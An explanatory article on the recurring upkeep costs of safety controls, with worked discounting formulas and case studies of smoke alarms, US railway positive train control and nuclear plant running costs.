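# The upkeep cost of safety controls and whether they last

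## What upkeep costs consist of and how they are measured

A safety control is any device, procedure, inspection or software meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Examples include smoke alarms, crash barriers, pilots' checklists, valves that shut a gas line when the pressure rises, and programs that screen requests to an AI model for dangerous content. *Health and safety critical control management* (2022), a guide from the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), defines controls about as broadly, including acts, engineered objects and systems.

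Almost every safety control has a purchase cost, which covers buying and installing it, and an upkeep cost. Upkeep cost is everything the owner spends each year to keep the control working: labour, testing, parts, computing, updates, training and oversight. Life-cycle cost is the purchase cost plus all upkeep and removal costs over the control's life, discounted to present value. *Types of Cost Estimates*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), divides a programme's life in much the same way, into development, production, operations and maintenance, and disposal.

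Buyers often consider only the initial cost, and this is well documented for road barriers. *Development of a cost assessment of vehicle restraint systems*, from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), reports that the authorities awarding barrier contracts had ignored all later costs. *Proposed method for estimating the costs of safety barrier life cycle* describes the same practice, and *Life-Cycle Cost Analyses for Road Barriers* (2016), a Swedish study, suggests that this may be because planners lack maintenance figures. Outside the roads sector, Leotta (2019), in *GAO Updated New and Coming Best Practice Guides*, reports that recent GAO audits found programme offices typically leaving some life-cycle costs out of their estimates.

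### The parts of upkeep

For some controls, such as lifeguards, nearly all the upkeep cost is labour. Testing means checking that a control would still act in an emergency. The North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal (2026) urges residents to test their smoke alarms monthly, which takes a minute with a broom handle. Engineers in chemical plants and on offshore platforms calculate the time between tests, called the test interval. Upkeep also includes parts. A smoke alarm needs new batteries, and OCFA, a Californian fire authority, passes on federal advice to replace the whole unit every ten years.

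Updates do for software what replacement parts do for equipment, as when a carmaker issues a new version of the program that controls its automatic emergency brakes. Training covers the people who have to respond. A household trains by rehearsing its fire escape plan, but most Americans haven't done so. OCFA cites figures from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a US standards body, showing that 71% of Americans have a plan and only 47% of those have practised it. Outside oversight covers costs such as the fee for the inspector who certifies a lift each year.

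Indirect costs often fall on people who never see the control's budget. Repairing a motorway barrier closes a lane and delays drivers, so the barrier cost worksheet from TRL, a British transport research company, lists traffic management and traffic delay as separate items alongside maintenance and repair. A bakery that stops its mixer for an hour to check the safety guard loses an hour of production. False positives, harmless events that a control flags or blocks, are another indirect cost. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) cites a 2010 poll of people whose alarm had sounded at least once in the past year, in which 73% named cooking as the cause and nobody named a fire.

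These costs are easy to leave off a budget, and they give people a reason to switch the control off. *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* (2024), from the product-testing organisation UL, lists alarms set off by cooking as the leading reason people disable smoke alarms. Any of these items is hard to separate from general maintenance, as US railways found with automatic train protection.

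### Four measures

Suppose a ferry company spends $150,000 a year maintaining a fire-suppression system. It can report that spending in at least four ways, and each leaves something out.

Cost per year is the simplest measure of upkeep, and any calculation over the system's whole life starts from it. But annual costs can vary widely. If the pumps need a $400,000 overhaul every ten years, the annual figure will be low for nine years and jump in the tenth. A fall in the annual figure is also ambiguous, because the accounts look the same whether the crew has become more efficient or has built up a maintenance backlog, meaning overdue safety work.

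Upkeep's share of the operating budget measures the system's financial burden on the company. Upkeep of $150,000 is 3% of a $5m budget. If fuel prices push the budget to $6m, the share drops to 2.5%, although the pumps and crew have not changed. The share also excludes whatever the company books as capital investment, so an operator who replaces worn equipment appears to spend less on upkeep than one who repairs it.

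Cost per unit of output is suited to comparing large and small operators, but it depends on the number of passengers as much as on the condition of the system. The system costs 15 cents per passenger at a million passengers a year and 30 cents at half a million, because pumps corrode regardless of how many people the boat carries. The figure also excludes the fares the company loses when a test keeps a boat at the dock.

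Measuring upkeep in staff hours makes it easier to compare across decades and countries, because inflation and local wages don't affect the figure. But this measure counts an apprentice's hour the same as a specialist's, and it leaves out parts and computing. If a company hands the work to a contractor, its own staff hours fall to nearly zero even though the work continues.

All four measures count effort, so a company that stopped maintaining the system would improve on every one of them. An upkeep cost figure therefore means little without a test result beside it. Mining Weekly's *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety* (2026) reports a related requirement in the mining council's updated guidance: the controls that protect workers from the worst accidents need a performance standard, an owner, and regular checks that they still work in practice.

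### Adding up the years

A safety control's purchase price is paid at the start, while its upkeep is paid over decades. To add the two, an analyst converts each future payment to its value today using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits lose value relative to present ones. Kneifel and Webb (2025), in *Life Cycle Costing Manual for the Federal Energy Management Program*, describe it as the rate that leaves an investor indifferent between money now and money later. At 5%, $100 due in five years is worth $78.35 today.

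A constant cost m, due at the end of each year for n years, has at discount rate r the present value

PV = m/(1 + r) + m/(1 + r)^2 + … + m/(1 + r)^n

Multiply both sides by (1 + r), subtract the original line, and nearly everything on the right cancels. What remains is r × PV = m − m(1 + r)^−n, and so

PV = m(1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r

Suppose the ferry company bought its system for $1m and expects to run it for 20 years at $150,000 a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the formula multiplies the yearly bill by 14.877, so the upkeep is worth about $2.2m today. At 7%, the multiplier is 10.594 and the upkeep is worth about $1.6m. The upkeep total passes the purchase price with the eighth annual payment at 3% and with the tenth at 7%. Over any 20-year life, upkeep outweighs purchase if the yearly bill is more than 6.7% of the purchase price at a 3% discount rate, or 9.4% at 7%. Whether the system is worth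 the total depends on the accidents it prevents, and judging that requires a decision rule.

The two rates come from US government practice. National Law Review explains that the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations, advised agencies to use both, and that a revision dropped the 7% rate and set a default starting at 2%. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* recounts that the budget office issued the revision in November 2023 and rescinded it in February 2025, which brought back the 2003 version. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the office that reviews federal regulations, uses 7% for OIRA's database of regulatory costs and savings. At 2%, the ferry company's upkeep would be valued at about $2.5m, nearly $900,000 more than at 7%, for the same work. A higher rate therefore makes controls with low purchase prices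 and high upkeep costs look less expensive.

So far the yearly bill has stayed flat. If it grows at a rate g, the formula becomes

PV = m/(r − g) × (1 − ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^n)

If the bills grow by 3% a year from a first bill of $150,000, their present value at a 7% discount rate rises from $1.6m to about $2.0m, and the twentieth bill is about $263,000. (Kneifel and Webb start the growth a year earlier, so the first bill is already 3% higher and the present value is $2.06m.) The formula divides by zero when growth equals the discount rate, but in that case every bill has the same present value. For the ferry company, with both rates at 3%, each of the twenty bills is worth about $146,000 today, or $2.9m in total.

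Analysts should treat inflation the same way in upkeep growth as in the discount rate. If they work in constant dollars, they should use a discount rate net of inflation and count only the growth in upkeep beyond inflation. Kneifel and Webb note that the federal method assumes no such growth for anything except energy. That assumption may be reasonable for cleaning an office, but it leads to an underestimate for a control whose upkeep rises faster than general prices.

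### Why upkeep rises or falls

Age is the most obvious reason upkeep costs rise. Hoffmann (2023), writing about structures that protect transport routes from rockfall and avalanches in *Life cycle costs and asset management*, observes that all transport infrastructure ages and degrades. Old equipment breaks more often and eventually becomes obsolete, meaning the owner can no longer find parts, suppliers or skilled staff at ordinary cost.

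Requirements also accumulate. Ahrens describes a certification rule, planned for 2020, that requires smoke alarms to resist cooking fumes and still react to burning polyurethane foam within three minutes. A household meets such a rule when it next replaces its alarms, and pays any added cost then. Threats also change. The North Carolina fire marshal now advises unplugging lithium-ion batteries once they have charged, a chore few homes had a generation ago. Software controls have the added problem that people actively look for ways around them.

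Upkeep costs can also fall. A crew that has serviced the same pumps for three years works faster than it did in its first year. An inspector who covers fifty boats costs less per boat than one who covers five. Better scheduling may help too. *Cost-effective maintenance of safety and security barriers in the chemical process industries* (Yuan, Reniers and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer search for the best maintenance intervals within economic limits. Automation or better parts can remove a task, as long-life lithium batteries did with the yearly battery change in smoke alarms.

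### When upkeep stops

The lithium battery also gives reason to be cautious about such savings. Between December 2011 and October 2012, Dallas firefighters revisited homes where lithium-powered alarms had been installed over the previous decade. Ahrens gives the results by alarm age, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Year after installation | Still in place | Working | In place but not working |
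|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 88% | 84% | 4% |
| 4th | 75% | 55% | 20% |
| 6th | 71% | 27% | 44% |
| 8th | 63% | 20% | 43% |
| 10th | 55% | 22% | 33% |

Each row covers a different group of homes, so differences between neighbourhoods or alarm models may account for some of the decline. The decline is still steep for a device with a "10-year battery". One likely cause is battery replacement. In a separate follow-up in five states, more than two-thirds of the alarms held a different kind of battery eight to ten years after installation. Ahrens thinks the reminder to change batteries when the clocks change leads some people to replace a lithium battery with an ordinary one, which then needs the yearly change that the programme was meant to eliminate.

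A control lapses when people stop maintaining it, whether or not anyone formally withdraws it. The lapse usually comes before the control fails. An alarm whose owner stops testing it in March may work until November, but during those months nobody knows whether it still works. Lapses are also hard to see from outside because the equipment stays installed and listed in the inventory. Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) reports a survey in which nearly all US households had an alarm but 61% tested it less often than recommended. NFPA's *Make Smoke Alarms Work For You* (2024) puts the share of households without a working alarm at 16%, or as many as 53 million people.

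A lapsed control can be worse than none if people still rely on it. For example, a hazard might kill 10 people a year when everyone knows there is no protection and takes care. If a new control prevents nine in ten deaths, people may reasonably take less care, to the point where 20 would die each year without it. While the control works, 2 people die each year. If it lapses and nobody notices, 20 die, twice as many as before the control existed. This increase occurs only because people take less care; if their behaviour had not changed, deaths would return to 10 a year.

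Fire statistics partly fit this pattern. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires Fact Sheet*, which covers 2009 to 2013, gives 0.53 deaths per 100 reported fires in homes with working alarms, 0.98 in homes with no alarm, and 1.89 where an alarm was present but did not operate. But the last group contains only fires large enough to set off an alarm, while the no-alarm group includes small fires unlikely to kill anybody. In homes with alarms, about one fire in six was too small to trigger them. If the same was true in homes without alarms, excluding those small fires would raise the no-alarm rate to roughly 1.2, still well below 1.89. Fire size therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from people relying on a dead alarm, or from other differences between households that let batteries die and households that never had an alarm. These figures are not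 enough to separate the two explanations.

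## Automatic train protection on US railways

Automatic train protection slows or stops a train when its driver fails to. The main US version, positive train control (PTC), is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. According to GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024), federal accident investigators counted 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018 that PTC could have prevented.

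In a PTC system, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed. Units beside the track report the state of signals and switches, and servers in the railway's office send information such as temporary speed limits. A communications network connects all three. If a train is heading for a work zone too fast and the driver doesn't brake, the onboard computer applies the brakes. GAO counts more than 20 major components, many developed specifically for PTC. One of the three main designs locates the train by satellite, and the other two use equipment embedded in the track.

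In 2008, Congress required railways to install PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains and on busy freight lines carrying chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. It later moved the deadline to 2018 and allowed railways that met certain conditions up to two more years. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, announced that PTC was fully working on every line that required it. By 2024 it covered nearly 59,000 route miles, according to the FRA's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024).

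### What commuter railways pay

In 2021, Congress told GAO to find out what commuter railways spend each year on operating and maintaining PTC. No federal rule required the railways to report that cost separately, so GAO sent a web survey to all 29 public commuter agencies that must have PTC, and 26 replied. Of those, 17 gave complete estimates for fiscal 2022, the first year in which every agency had the full system running. A complete estimate covered a whole year and every type of cost: materials, contracts, the agency's own labour, utilities and miscellaneous items. An agency could omit a type only for a good reason, such as having counted it under another heading.

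Among those 17 agencies, PTC upkeep ranged from less than 1% to 12% of total operating costs, with a median of about 4%. The median cost was about $2.4m, and 13 of the 17 estimates were below $5m. The agencies produced these estimates themselves, and GAO checked them for errors and judged them reliable enough to report.

Even a 4% share can be hard to fund because it comes from the operating budget, which normally gets little federal money. In fiscal 2019, the last normal year before the pandemic, federal funds covered on average 37% of commuter agencies' capital costs but only 10% of their operating costs. State and local governments and passengers paid the rest of the operating costs. An agency can therefore get substantial federal help to buy a safety control but much less to maintain it. Pandemic relief temporarily raised the federal share of operating costs to 38% in fiscal 2021.

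Of the 17 agencies that gave complete projections, 15 also expected higher costs in fiscal 2025 than in 2023. Their forecast increases ranged from 0.9% to 112%, with a median of about 14%. The median cost across all 17 agencies rose by 47%, from $3.0m to $4.5m. These growth figures can differ because the agency with the median cost may not be the same each year. The 14% figure is a better guide to a typical agency's growth.

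The two agencies that expected savings gave different reasons. One planned to cut staff positions now that installation was over. The other had to replace an expensive item in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025. Only the first agency expected a lasting saving, because the second was between large bills, like the ferry company in the years between pump overhauls.

### Costs that cannot be separated

Most agencies told GAO they had trouble working out what they had spent on PTC in previous years. The table shows how many agencies each obstacle affected, and how many of those said it made the estimate extremely or very challenging.

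| Obstacle | Agencies affected | Extremely or very challenging |
|---|---|---|
| PTC sits on top of an older signal system | 25 | 12 |
| Agreements with railways using the agency's track don't list PTC costs | 15 | 7 |
| Agreements to use another railway's track don't list PTC costs | 12 | 7 |
| Service contracts don't list PTC costs | 13 | 7 |
| Agency doesn't track some employees' PTC work separately | 18 | 9 |

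The first obstacle is partly one of definition. Suppose a technician drives out to inspect a signal and, on the same visit, checks a PTC radio beside it. The visit costs $400, and would have cost $350 without the radio. The railway could charge PTC $50, which is what it would save by removing the radio, or $200, which is an equal share of the visit. Both methods are defensible, but a railway deciding whether to keep PTC needs the $50 figure, while one dividing its maintenance bill among several users of the track may prefer the $200. GAO asked for the portion of each cost "attributable" to PTC, which allows either method, so some of the spread between 1% and 12% may come from differences in how railways divide shared costs.

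One agency said it would have to create new job codes to find out how much time its staff spent on positive train control (PTC), but it had found that people used its codes less accurately as they became more detailed. A few agencies were still paying for PTC from their capital budgets, so some of their spending didn't count as operating cost.

Of the 25 agencies that answered questions about future costs, 18 said that depending on a single supplier also made those costs extremely or very challenging to project. Some PTC parts come from only one company, which can raise its prices without warning. Sixteen agencies said the same about not knowing when they would have to upgrade software or hardware. One pointed out that budgeting to replace PTC software is difficult because it is hard to know when it will become obsolete.

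An agency can't easily protect funding for positive train control (PTC) if it can't separate PTC costs from its other costs. If managers cut the signal department's budget by 5%, the accounts won't show whether spending on PTC testing fell by 5%, by much more or not at all. Safety managers would have to check test records and fault reports to find out.

### Why small operators pay more per passenger

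GAO compared the 17 estimates with the size of each agency. An agency with 10% more passengers had upkeep costs about 4% higher on average, and one with 10% more route miles of PTC had costs about 6% higher. Because a few very large railways would have dominated the comparison, GAO took the logarithm of each figure before fitting a straight line. The slope of such a line relates percentage changes in size to percentage changes in cost, so cost grows roughly in line with

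ridership^0.4 or route miles^0.6

If that pattern holds, an agency with half as many passengers as another pays about 76% as much for PTC, or 1.5 times as much per passenger. An agency with a tenth as many passengers pays about 40% as much, or four times as much per passenger. Smaller agencies are at less of a disadvantage when size is measured by track, since one with half the route miles pays about 66% as much, or 1.3 times as much per mile.

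A likely explanation is that much of the work doesn't depend on the railway's size. Even a short line needs office servers, software updates and somebody who understands the system. Nuclear plants with a single reactor have a similar problem. Small railways might lower their costs by sharing servers or specialists, although GAO's survey didn't test this.

GAO cautions that the 17 agencies were not a random sample, so their figures may not apply to the others, and that it did not control for other influences on cost, including the type of PTC. If small railways tended to choose a cheaper type, for example, the comparison would understate how much being small raises costs.

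The comparison also covers different agencies in a single year, so it can't show what happens when one agency shrinks. That agency's PTC bill might not fall, just as the ferry company's pumps cost the same to maintain however many people are on board. This matters because commuter railways lost many passengers during the pandemic, and some officials told GAO they were worried about paying for PTC in future.

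### What the regulator expected in 2010

The Federal Railroad Administration issued its first regulations on positive train control (PTC) in January 2010, in *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010). At a 7% discount rate, the accompanying cost-benefit analysis put the cost over 20 years at about $9.5bn and the safety benefit from prevented accidents at about $440m. At 3%, the cost was about $13.2bn and the benefit about $674m. Either way, the expected cost was roughly 20 times the safety benefit. This result could not stop the programme, because Congress had already ordered the railways to install PTC.

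More than half of the cost was upkeep. FRA assumed that maintaining the equipment would cost 15% of its purchase price every year, which came to about $5.5bn of the $9.5bn. The upkeep total is proportional to the assumed rate. The table shows the effect of other rates, with FRA's other assumptions and the 7% discount rate unchanged.

| Yearly maintenance rate | Total cost over 20 years | Cost per dollar of safety benefit |
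|---|---|---|
| 15% (FRA's assumption) | $9.5bn | $22 |
| 10% | $7.7bn | $18 |
| 5% | $5.9bn | $13 |
| 0% | $4.1bn | $9 |

Each percentage point on the maintenance rate adds about $365m to the cost, which is more than four-fifths of the safety benefit. A small error in the rate could therefore matter more than a large error in the number of accidents prevented. But even with a maintenance rate of zero, the cost would have exceeded the benefit, because the purchase cost alone was about nine times the benefit.

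The maintenance rate matters more once the railways have bought the equipment, because they can't recover most of the purchase cost and only future upkeep and future benefits are left to compare. On FRA's 2010 figures, the safety benefit would cover the upkeep only if annual maintenance cost about 1.2% of the purchase price or less. That is a strong argument against PTC if the figures are right, but they were forecasts about a system that hardly existed yet. GAO's survey can't confirm or correct the 15% assumption, because GAO compared upkeep with operating budgets, not with the equipment's purchase price.

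### Does the upkeep keep PTC working?

Better evidence now exists on how reliably PTC works. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues analysed help-desk records from four unnamed railways for FRA, which published their *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* in July 2026. The records cover only 2018 to 2020, when PTC was still new.

The main safety measure was the share of operating time in which PTC was actively protecting the train. It rose from 95.23% in an earlier phase of the research to 99.79%, so unprotected running fell from nearly five hours in every 100 to about 13 minutes. Software faults became much less frequent as the systems matured, and human errors became somewhat less frequent as crews gained experience.

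PTC also stopped trains unnecessarily about 183 times per million train-miles. The industry had once aimed for no more than one false brake application per million train-miles, although the figure of 183 covers a wider range of unnecessary stops. Faults and errors involving PTC reduced train speeds by only about 0.2% on average, but an individual train could be delayed much more. In the model, replacing a lead locomotive with faulty equipment was assumed to take 90 minutes on average.

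The best use of an upkeep budget depends on whether the railway wants to reduce delays or unprotected running. Human error was the largest cause of train delay, while faulty onboard hardware was the largest cause of unprotected running. Vieira and colleagues estimated that making human errors 2.5 times less frequent would cut total delay by more than 18%, and that the same reduction in onboard hardware faults would cut unprotected time by 45%. A railway that judged PTC by punctuality might therefore spend its money on training crews, even though replacing hardware would do more for safety. The study includes no cost estimate for either improvement, so it doesn't show which offers better value.

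Poor records limited this work too. Help desk staff often entered free text, and the railways classified faults differently. At the start of 2020, one railway could not assign a cause to more than 30% of its PTC problems, although that share fell during the year. Most records also didn't identify the failed part. Vieira and colleagues concluded that the data were not yet good enough for a fully reliable improvement plan.

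The largest gap in the evidence is about aging equipment. Vieira and colleagues expect hardware failures to increase as components near the end of their lives, but records from 2018 to 2020 can't show when that will happen or what it will cost. Faults continued in 2023, when PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, which also knew of eight outages that affected several trains at once.

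### Switching PTC off to repair it

Some maintenance requires a railway to turn PTC off. Until the end of 2022, temporary rules let a railway notify FRA, disable the system for repairs and keep running trains under special operating rules. They also let trains whose PTC failed to start depart at reduced speed. A railway that wants to run trains during a planned outage must now apply to FRA, which has 45 days to decide once it has a complete application.

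Even routine computer maintenance can require an application to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). In February 2026, Chicago's commuter railway asked for two planned outages to maintain its network and upgrade its firewall hardware (FRA, 2026). The process can move faster in an emergency. On 5 December 2025, two Florida railways applied to keep running during an outage (FRA, *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate*, 2025). Their office servers had failed, and FRA let trains run without PTC until the end of 8 December, with speed limits and other precautions (PolicyRisk, *Feds Let Florida Trains Run with Broken Crash-Prevention Computers*, 2025). The public had until 19 December to comment, eleven days after the permission ran out.

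In October 2024, FRA proposed clearer rules for three situations. Empty passenger trains with broken PTC could travel to a repair yard under strict conditions. Railways planning a PTC outage would have to explain why they needed it, why it couldn't be shorter and how they would protect trains in the meantime. If a fault stopped PTC from starting on several trains at once, they could run for 24 hours at reduced speed. After that they would have to slow to "restricted speed", which lets a train stop within half the distance the driver can see and is never above 20 mph.

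FRA estimated that the changes would bring net benefits of $81.8m over ten years at a 2% discount rate, nearly all of them savings for the railways. The railways strongly supported the proposal. Unions accepted the aim of keeping trains moving but worried that more flexibility would let railways put off repairs. The tightening speed limit is meant to prevent this. One commuter railway told FRA that even a single slow train can delay many others. Railways therefore have a reason not to overuse such exceptions, whereas a dead smoke alarm does not disrupt a household's daily routine.

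The proposal had not changed the rules on PTC failures by 8 July 2026, when eCFR's *PTC system use and failures* still contained the exceptions that expired in 2022. If PTC fails during a journey on a line with ordinary block signals, a passenger train may continue at up to 59 mph and most freight trains at up to 49 mph. If the fault is in the locomotive's equipment, the train may go no farther than the next designated repair point.

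In a smaller change, completed in July 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) dropped a twice-yearly performance report because a 2021 law already required railways to submit the same information (FRA, *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement*, 2025). This reduced paperwork without reducing what the regulator knows about failures of positive train control.

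## Running costs of US nuclear plants

US nuclear operators have reported their running costs to the federal government for decades, so their records can show how costs change as equipment ages and rules accumulate. Records from the first years of PTC cannot show this. A nuclear plant's safety controls include emergency pumps, backup generators, guards and operators trained to handle accidents. The same maintenance department usually looks after the emergency pumps and the equipment that makes electricity, so the accounts rarely separate the two kinds of work.

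### Costs after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, failed equipment and human error caused an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactor safety, responded by requiring more operator training and redesigned control rooms. The NRC later asked the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, to study what was driving up plants' running costs. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Costs* (1995), the third report in the EIA's series, covers 69 plants with about 95% of the industry's capacity.

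Between 1974 and 1993, the average cost of operating and maintaining US nuclear plants rose from $22 to $96 per kilowatt of capacity, after adjusting for inflation. Nearly all of the increase came before 1988. About two-thirds of the money went on labour. At a typical plant in the late 1980s, security workers made up 17% of the staff on site, slightly more than the people operating the reactor. Spending on new and replacement equipment rose from $12 per kilowatt in 1974 to $62 in 1984, then fell to $29 by 1993. In earlier case studies, NRC requirements accounted for roughly half of this equipment spending.

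The true operating costs were higher, by up to 30%, because the figures leave out insurance, the NRC's fees and some staff benefits.

### How much of the growth came from regulation

EIA separated the causes using regression, a statistical method that estimates how costs change with one factor while the others stay the same. It compared each plant's yearly costs with that plant's own average, so a plant with an expensive design would not distort the results. The analysis of operating costs used 854 yearly records from 1975 to 1992. EIA measured regulation by the running total of NRC actions, including new rules, guides, bulletins and letters.

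The table shows how much each factor added to operating and maintenance costs per kilowatt in an average year, in 1993 dollars. It combines EIA's two rows for input prices.

| Factor | 1975–1987 | 1987–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| NRC regulatory actions | +$7.48 | +$8.72 |
| NRC enforcement (fines) | +$1.61 | +$0.86 |
| Price of replacement power | +$3.09 | −$3.43 |
| Plant age | −$0.27 | −$0.69 |
| Prices of labour, materials, fuel and capital | −$3.58 | −$4.14 |
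| Other and unexplained | −$3.28 | +$1.08 |
| Total | +$5.06 | +$2.40 |

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that each Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) action added about $40,000 to a plant's yearly costs. The NRC took about 105 actions a year in the 1980s, so each year's actions added roughly $4m to a plant's yearly costs. EIA got a similar figure, $4m to $5m a year, when it left out the number of actions and measured the cost growth that other factors could not explain. On these estimates, regulation alone would have raised costs by more than they actually rose, but other factors offset part of the increase.

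The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because any cause that grew steadily during those years would produce the same result. The industry's experience, measured in years of reactor operation, grew almost exactly in step with the number of NRC actions. When EIA used experience instead of the number of actions, its model explained costs nearly as well. EIA therefore treated the regulatory figure as the combined effect of regulation and learning. Regulation added more to costs than the table shows if learning reduced them, as one would normally expect, but less if some other trend was pushing them up.

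The count is also crude because a letter counts as much as a formal rule. About two-thirds of the 1,652 actions between 1975 and 1992 were information notices and letters, which plants were not legally required to act on, although most did. Regulation was probably the largest cause of the growth, but $7.48 is not a precise estimate of its cost. Some of the extra spending also improved performance. The average plant's capacity factor (its output as a share of the maximum possible) rose from about 54% in 1983 to 70% in 1990.

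Cost growth slowed after 1987 mainly because replacement power, the electricity an owner has to buy when its reactor is out of service, became cheaper. Lighter regulation does not explain the slowdown, because the estimated effect of NRC actions increased. When replacement power is expensive, owners have more reason to spend money on avoiding breakdowns. A day's outage cost about $250,000, and the typical plant was out of service for about 100 days a year. In states that rewarded utilities for good performance, plants spent about $5m a year more on operation and maintenance than otherwise identical plants. Upkeep spending thus depended on what a working reactor was worth to its owner as well as on what the plant needed.

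### The cost of aging

EIA found no measurable effect of plant age on operating and maintenance costs. This may be because staff became more efficient at about the same rate as the equipment wore out, or because owners let performance decline instead of paying for more maintenance.

Aging raised equipment spending, but only in plants more than six years old. Each additional year of age added $2 to $4 per kilowatt, or roughly 10% of the average. The industry got better at major repairs, and between 1982 and 1992 the yearly increase for an older plant fell by about a third. The average plant in 1992 was only 14 years old, so these results are weak evidence about today's reactors, which are more than 40 years old on average according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*.

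### Costs since 2002

*Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), published by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), gives more recent figures. It reports average costs in 2023 dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), about as much electricity as an American home uses in five weeks.

| Year | Fuel | Capital | Operating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $7.04 | $4.82 | $22.87 | $34.74 |
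| 2012 | $9.44 | $14.45 | $28.93 | $52.83 |
| 2016 | $8.37 | $8.39 | $25.43 | $42.18 |
| 2020 | $6.68 | $6.20 | $21.20 | $34.08 |
| 2023 | $5.32 | $7.06 | $19.38 | $31.76 |

Operating costs rose by 26% from 2002 to 2012 and then fell by 33%, ending below their 2002 level. Capital costs tripled and then halved.

The cost of safety requirements is easiest to see in the capital figures. Capital spending to meet regulations rose from $786m in 2006 to $2.52bn in 2014, then fell to $341m in 2023. The 2023 amount was about 44 cents per MWh, or 1.4% of the total cost.

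Costs seem to have stopped falling. The World Nuclear Association gives a total of $33.74 per MWh for 2024 and $54.10 for 2012, both in 2024 dollars. Converting NEI's 2023 figure to 2024 dollars at the same rate gives about $32.50, so costs rose by nearly 4% in 2024 after inflation. A few large projects could account for a single year's rise.

These figures come from an industry that wants the government to support existing plants. The underlying data come from EUCG, which collects them so that operators can compare themselves with one another. An independent check is hard to find, since even the 2025 cost estimates from NLR, a US national laboratory, rely partly on NEI for the operating costs of large reactors. The totals also exclude property taxes, interest, depreciation and the storage of used fuel, so they understate what owners pay.

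The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) does not list safety upkeep as a separate cost, which is the most serious limitation of its figures for this subject. It divides operating costs into categories such as engineering, training and "loss prevention". Its regulatory category covers only capital spending, so it leaves out the wages of people who maintain the equipment once it is installed.

### Guards and emergency equipment

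After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to add guards, patrols and barriers. Barriers are mostly a purchase, so they appear in capital costs for a few years. Guards remain an operating cost for as long as the plant runs, and each post needs several people to staff it around the clock. NEI publishes no separate yearly figure for security, but it reports that no single category drove the rise in operating costs between 2002 and 2012, so guards can explain only part of that rise.

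The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led American plants to buy more safety equipment. A tsunami had flooded the plant and disabled its backup power, and the reactors overheated. The American programme, called FLEX, relies on portable pumps and generators that workers can connect if the installed equipment fails. The World Nuclear Association counts 61 FLEX centres around the country and two national ones, which together can send help to any plant within 24 hours. Capital spending on Fukushima-related work peaked at $1.41bn in 2015.

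Neither association gives a yearly cost for storing, testing and staffing this equipment, but a rough calculation shows that it could be too small to notice in the totals. If yearly upkeep is 5% to 15% of the purchase price (the Federal Railroad Administration assumed 15% for PTC), the $1.41bn spent in 2015 would lead to $70m to $210m of upkeep a year, or 9 to 27 cents per MWh. Even 27 cents is only about 1.4% of operating costs, which changed by more than that in most years. The full programme took several years and would cost more to maintain, although some of the money went on things other than equipment.

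Regulatory capital spending fell after 2014 mostly because plants had finished buying equipment. They still have to start the generators regularly, replace hoses and train new staff to connect the equipment.

### Plants with one reactor

In 2023, plants with a single reactor cost $41.62 per MWh to run, while plants with two or more cost $29.53.

| Cost per MWh | One reactor | Two or more | Difference |
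|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | $5.50 | $5.27 | $0.23 |
| Capital | $10.72 | $6.23 | $4.49 |
| Operating | $25.40 | $18.03 | $7.37 |
| Total | $41.62 | $29.53 | $12.09 |

Fuel costs per reactor are nearly the same at plants with one reactor and plants with several, because each reactor burns its own fuel. Most of the difference is in operating costs. Many of these cover the whole site, so a second reactor can share the fence, the guards at the gate and the emergency plan.

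The operating figures allow a rough estimate of these fixed costs. Suppose every multi-reactor plant had exactly two reactors, each the same size as the reactor at a single-reactor plant. If F is the fixed cost of the site and v is the cost that comes with each reactor, both per MWh of one reactor's output, then

F + v = 25.40 and F/2 + v = 18.03

Subtracting gives F/2 = 7.37, so F is $14.74 and v is $10.66. Fixed costs would make up 58% of operating costs at a single-reactor plant. This share is probably too high, because some sites have three reactors and reactors at single-reactor sites are often smaller. On the same assumptions, two reactors cost 42% more to operate than one. GAO found a similar pattern in what commuter railways pay for PTC.

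Owning several plants seems to reduce costs much less than having several reactors at one site. Companies with one plant paid $32.22 per MWh in 2023, only 59 cents more than companies with several. Some one-plant companies have more than one reactor at their site, though, which may hide a larger difference. EIA also found little evidence that running other plants lowered a utility's operating costs.

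### Why some plants closed early

According to NEI, thirteen reactors have closed prematurely, most of them at least partly because of market pressures. Cheap natural gas and growing renewable generation pushed down wholesale electricity prices. NEI also blames market design, arguing that electricity markets do not pay nuclear plants for providing reliable power without carbon emissions.

High upkeep costs made some plants much more vulnerable to closure than others. NEI names ten reactors that closed after the NRC had renewed their licences. Nine of them appear in EIA's ranking of 66 plants by operating and maintenance cost for 1990 to 1993, all among the 27 most expensive. The three most expensive plants, Oyster Creek, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, have all closed. Costs from the early 1990s thus gave a fair indication of which plants would close decades later. They don't show that safety work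 was responsible, because most of these plants were also small, and small plants cost more per kilowatt for many reasons.

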